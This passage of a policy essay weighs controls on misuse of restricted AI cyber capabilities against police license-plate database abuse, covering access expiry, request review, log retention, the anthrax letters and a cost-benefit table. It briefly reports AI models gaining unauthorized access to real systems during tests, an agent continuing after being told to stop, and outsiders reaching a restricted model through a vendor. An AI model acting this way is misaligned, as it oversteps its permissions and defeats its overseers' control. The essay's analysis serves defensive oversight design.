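An automatic lockout might have cut short the alleged searches in Shively, but it could also lock out legitimate users in a real emergency, when their activity can look abnormal too. The police chase in Norfolk involved hundreds of searches for one plate, and an incident responder may well be working at 3 a.m. on a network they have never seen.

A false alarm can do less harm to a vetted AI user than to a police officer. An officer who is locked out loses the whole database, but an AI developer can put a suspected user back under the safeguards that apply to the public while someone investigates, and the user still has a capable model for other work. If the signs point to a stolen login, full suspension is better, because the account's rightful owner would want it too.

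Access should also end when the work does. The IRS failed to ensure this for thousands of people on leave, though it had their personnel records. An AI developer doesn't have its customers' personnel records, so it depends on their administrators to remove people. It would help if access expired at the end of a contract or after six months unless someone renewed it. Renewals are a nuisance, and a forgotten one could leave a security team without its tools when it needs them, so the system would have to warn people well in advance.

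Developers need the same discipline with their own suppliers. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat gained access to the restricted Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's practices. About two weeks later, they reportedly still had access but had not used it for attacks. Anthropic had chosen the companies in Project Glasswing carefully, but this group got in through one of Anthropic's vendors.

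Closing an account does not take back what the user has already learned. A car's location is out of date within hours, but a working exploit is useful until the victim installs a fix, and a method for making a virus more dangerous may be useful indefinitely.

### Limiting access to the task

The FBI's most effective change was probably to leave foreign intelligence out of ordinary searches unless the user chose to include it. OpenAI has built Daybreak in much the same way. Even after approval, an administrator must enable the relaxed safeguards for particular groups or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then switch them on.

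A switch that stays off until the user turns it on prevents accidents, but someone who means harm will turn it on. Limits also fail if they depend on how users describe their own work. Flock plans to let cities choose which types of offense outside agencies may search their data for, but ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* objects that officers have got around similar filters by choosing an acceptable label. OpenAI's limits on projects and models do not have this weakness, because the system can detect which project and model a request uses.

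Narrow access limits suit predictable work, such as a company scanning its own code. They suit incident response much less, because responders cannot predict what access they will need, just as hospitals cannot predict which staff a patient will need. People with unpredictable work need broad access, so their logs need more thorough review.

### Reading the whole request

A license plate search consists of a plate number and perhaps a one-word reason. When the officer in Shively allegedly gave a drug investigation as his reason, nothing else in the search contradicted him. A request to an AI model reveals much more. If someone claims to be testing their employer's website but pastes in another company's login page, the request itself contradicts the claim. Software can also check every request, so a developer does not have the problem of the Illinois administrator who could not pick out improper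 queries among 10,000.

Reading requests one at a time is not enough. Anthropic reports that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Each task may look like routine research. Even a full history may not reveal that an incident responder is planning extortion.

### Customers who do not want a log

Unlike a police department, an AI customer has a legitimate reason to want its logs deleted, because they contain its own secrets, including unreleased code and unfixed security weaknesses. A police search log protects the people whose records officers look up and does little harm to honest officers.

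Anthropic predicted in a risk report that its 30-day retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but it considered the rule essential for catching attacks that span many requests (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, however, eligible customers can now use the Fable models for internal work without any retention until the new safeguards are ready. Filters still check each request as it arrives.

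OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Cyber is better. A project that keeps no data must have Private Safety Processing set up before it can use the model, so that automated systems can connect related requests that OpenAI's staff never see.

### Misuse without a victim who complains

Many of the earlier plate-reader cases came to light because a woman noticed that a former partner knew too much about where she had been. When someone uses an AI model to prepare an attack, there is no victim yet who might get a strange text message or look up their plate on a website, so the first sign of trouble may be the attack itself.

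AI developers have to find nearly all misuse themselves, so they learn very little from an absence of complaints. A police chief also learns little from it, but residents might at least come forward. Developers therefore lose more by deleting logs or handing the review to customers.

### Agents that act under a person's login

In Frankfurt, investigators could not establish who had searched under one officer's account. AI agents create a new version of this problem because they carry out long tasks with little supervision. A log may record that a vetted user's account probed a stranger's network but not whether the user asked the agent to do so.

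In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, without any tester intending it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after its user has told it to stop. Vetting users does not prevent either problem, since both can happen when the user is honest.

Logs for agents should therefore record the person's instructions separately from the steps the agent chose. The agent should also have narrower permissions than the person, such as access only to a listed set of systems. Thresholds for abnormal use also need to change. Two thousand searches in five months stood out for a patrol officer, but an agent could make that many requests in an ordinary afternoon.

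### The anthrax letters

Most misuse of records harms one person or one family at a time. The anthrax letters are the best-known American case in which an insider may have used a restricted capability to kill. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and cleaning the buildings on Capitol Hill cost $27 million.

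After seven years, the FBI attributed the letters to a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had worked there since 1980 and looked after the flask of spores that investigators considered the source. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

Part of that evidence is disputed. The FBI had asked for an outside review of its science, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The National Academies, to which the council belongs, titled a press release on the review *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. The spores in the letters were consistent with the flask but had not come directly from it. Good Morning America reported that they would have required at least one further growth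 step and that the data did not rule out other sources.

The Justice Department also relied on evidence that the review did not cover, such as the scientist's late nights alone in the laboratory and the sale of similar envelopes near his home. This evidence makes the case against him stronger than the genetics alone would, but the case remains unproven. Investigators had earlier focused on a different former researcher at the institute, whom they later cleared because he had never had access to the flask.

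The failure of vetting is easier to establish than the scientist's guilt. A federal judge ordered a review of his mental health history, and the review panel found that this history would have disqualified him from a clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if the Army had known about it. He had named a former psychiatrist on his forms, but the investigators never interviewed her or read her records, according to CBS News. ABC News (2011) reported that he had also left out key information and that the Army had not followed up on contradictions. The panel's chairman had been an FBI consultant on the case, so the panel was not a neutral judge of who sent the letters, but that has little bearing on whether investigators contacted the psychiatrist.

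In most of the plate-reader cases, there was probably nothing to find when the officer was hired. In this case, some of the warning signs were there from the start, though the alleged motive came later. The Justice Department thought the researcher feared the end of the vaccine program he had worked on for more than 20 years.

The panel made 14 recommendations on personnel screening. It wanted employers to examine medical records more thoroughly and applicants to consent to their release as a condition of clearance, according to The Washington Times (2011). An AI developer could hardly ask for the medical records of a customer's staff. A more practical lesson is to verify the information applicants provide. Anthropic, for example, could ask a random sample of organizations for evidence of the background checks they say they run.

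An audit would have had very little time to work. The scientist allegedly spent unusual hours alone in the laboratory in the days before each mailing, which he had not done before and did not do again. The first letters were in the mail by September 18, a week after the September 11 attacks. A weekly review would have given supervisors one chance to question him, and a supervisor at a biodefense laboratory might have accepted almost any explanation that week. Doctors did not diagnose the first case of inhalation anthrax until October 3. A rule against working alone with the flask would have been more useful because it would have worked before the harm occurred.

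### Frequent small harms and rare large ones

A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of misuse need different controls:

expected harm per year = users × misuse rate × chance that harm comes before detection × harm per case

A stalker does harm gradually, so for plate readers the third term is the chance that any one improper search comes before detection. A weekly audit that caught the Shively searches in the first week or two would have prevented roughly nine in ten of them. Someone planning an attack may need only a few answers from a model, and the harm then comes all at once, so suspending the account the following week would often be too late.

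The figures below are assumptions, except for Flock's 140,000 users. The $1 billion harm equals 100 deaths valued at $10 million each. With no controls, the chance that harm comes before detection is 100 percent.

| | Plate readers | Dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 140,000 | 10,000 |
| Misuse rate per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm per case | $50,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected harm, no controls | $7 million | $100 million |
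| Chance that harm comes before detection, with a weekly audit | 10% | 80% |
| Expected harm with the audit | $0.7 million | $80 million |
| Uses that would need approval each year | 14 million | 20,000 |
| Cost of approving them | $70 million | $4 million |
| Expected harm if approval stops half the misuse | $3.5 million | $50 million |

The approval costs are based on five minutes of a supervisor's time for a plate search ($5) and an hour of a specialist's time for a dangerous request ($200).

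For plate readers, approving every search would cost ten times as much as all the harm it was meant to prevent. The audit prevents more harm, and people have to review only the searches it flags. For the AI capability, the audit is still worth having because it prevents $20 million of harm a year, but $80 million of harm remains. Approval prevents $50 million of harm and costs $4 million.

Using both approval and the audit would leave about $40 million in harm, if the audit works equally well on the misuse that approval misses. A developer should then consider refusing the requests altogether. Once the cost of approval is included, refusal is better unless the 20,000 uses are worth more than about $2,200 each on average, assuming a refused user can't get the same help from another model.

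The result depends heavily on the misuse rate and the harm per case, and nobody knows either number. If each case does $1 billion of harm, approval pays for itself when at least one user in 1.25 million misuses the capability each year. If each case does as much harm as the anthrax letters, $77 million counting only the five deaths and the Capitol Hill cleanup, approval only about breaks even at the assumed misuse rate. The argument for approval is therefore strongest for capabilities that could do much more damage than the letters did, such as help with a disease that spreads from person to person.

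At the assumed rates, the plate-reader network has 140 misuse cases a year, enough to show whether an audit is working, while the AI program averages one every ten years and has a 61 percent chance of going five years without any. So a developer could have a clean record for years even if its controls barely work. It would learn more by planting fake misuse among the real requests, as Fabbri and LeFevre did with hospital records, and counting how much its reviewers and approvers catch.
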